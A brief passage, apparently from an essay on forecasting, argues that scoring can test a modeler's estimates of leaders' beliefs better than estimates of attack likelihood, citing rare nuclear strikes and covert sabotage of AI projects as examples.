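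Scoring can test a modeler's estimates of what leaders believe much better than it can test estimates of how likely those beliefs are to lead to an attack. Missile strikes between nuclear powers are too rare to provide enough cases to score. Covert sabotage of AI projects might eventually provide enough, but only if the victims noticed it and told the public.
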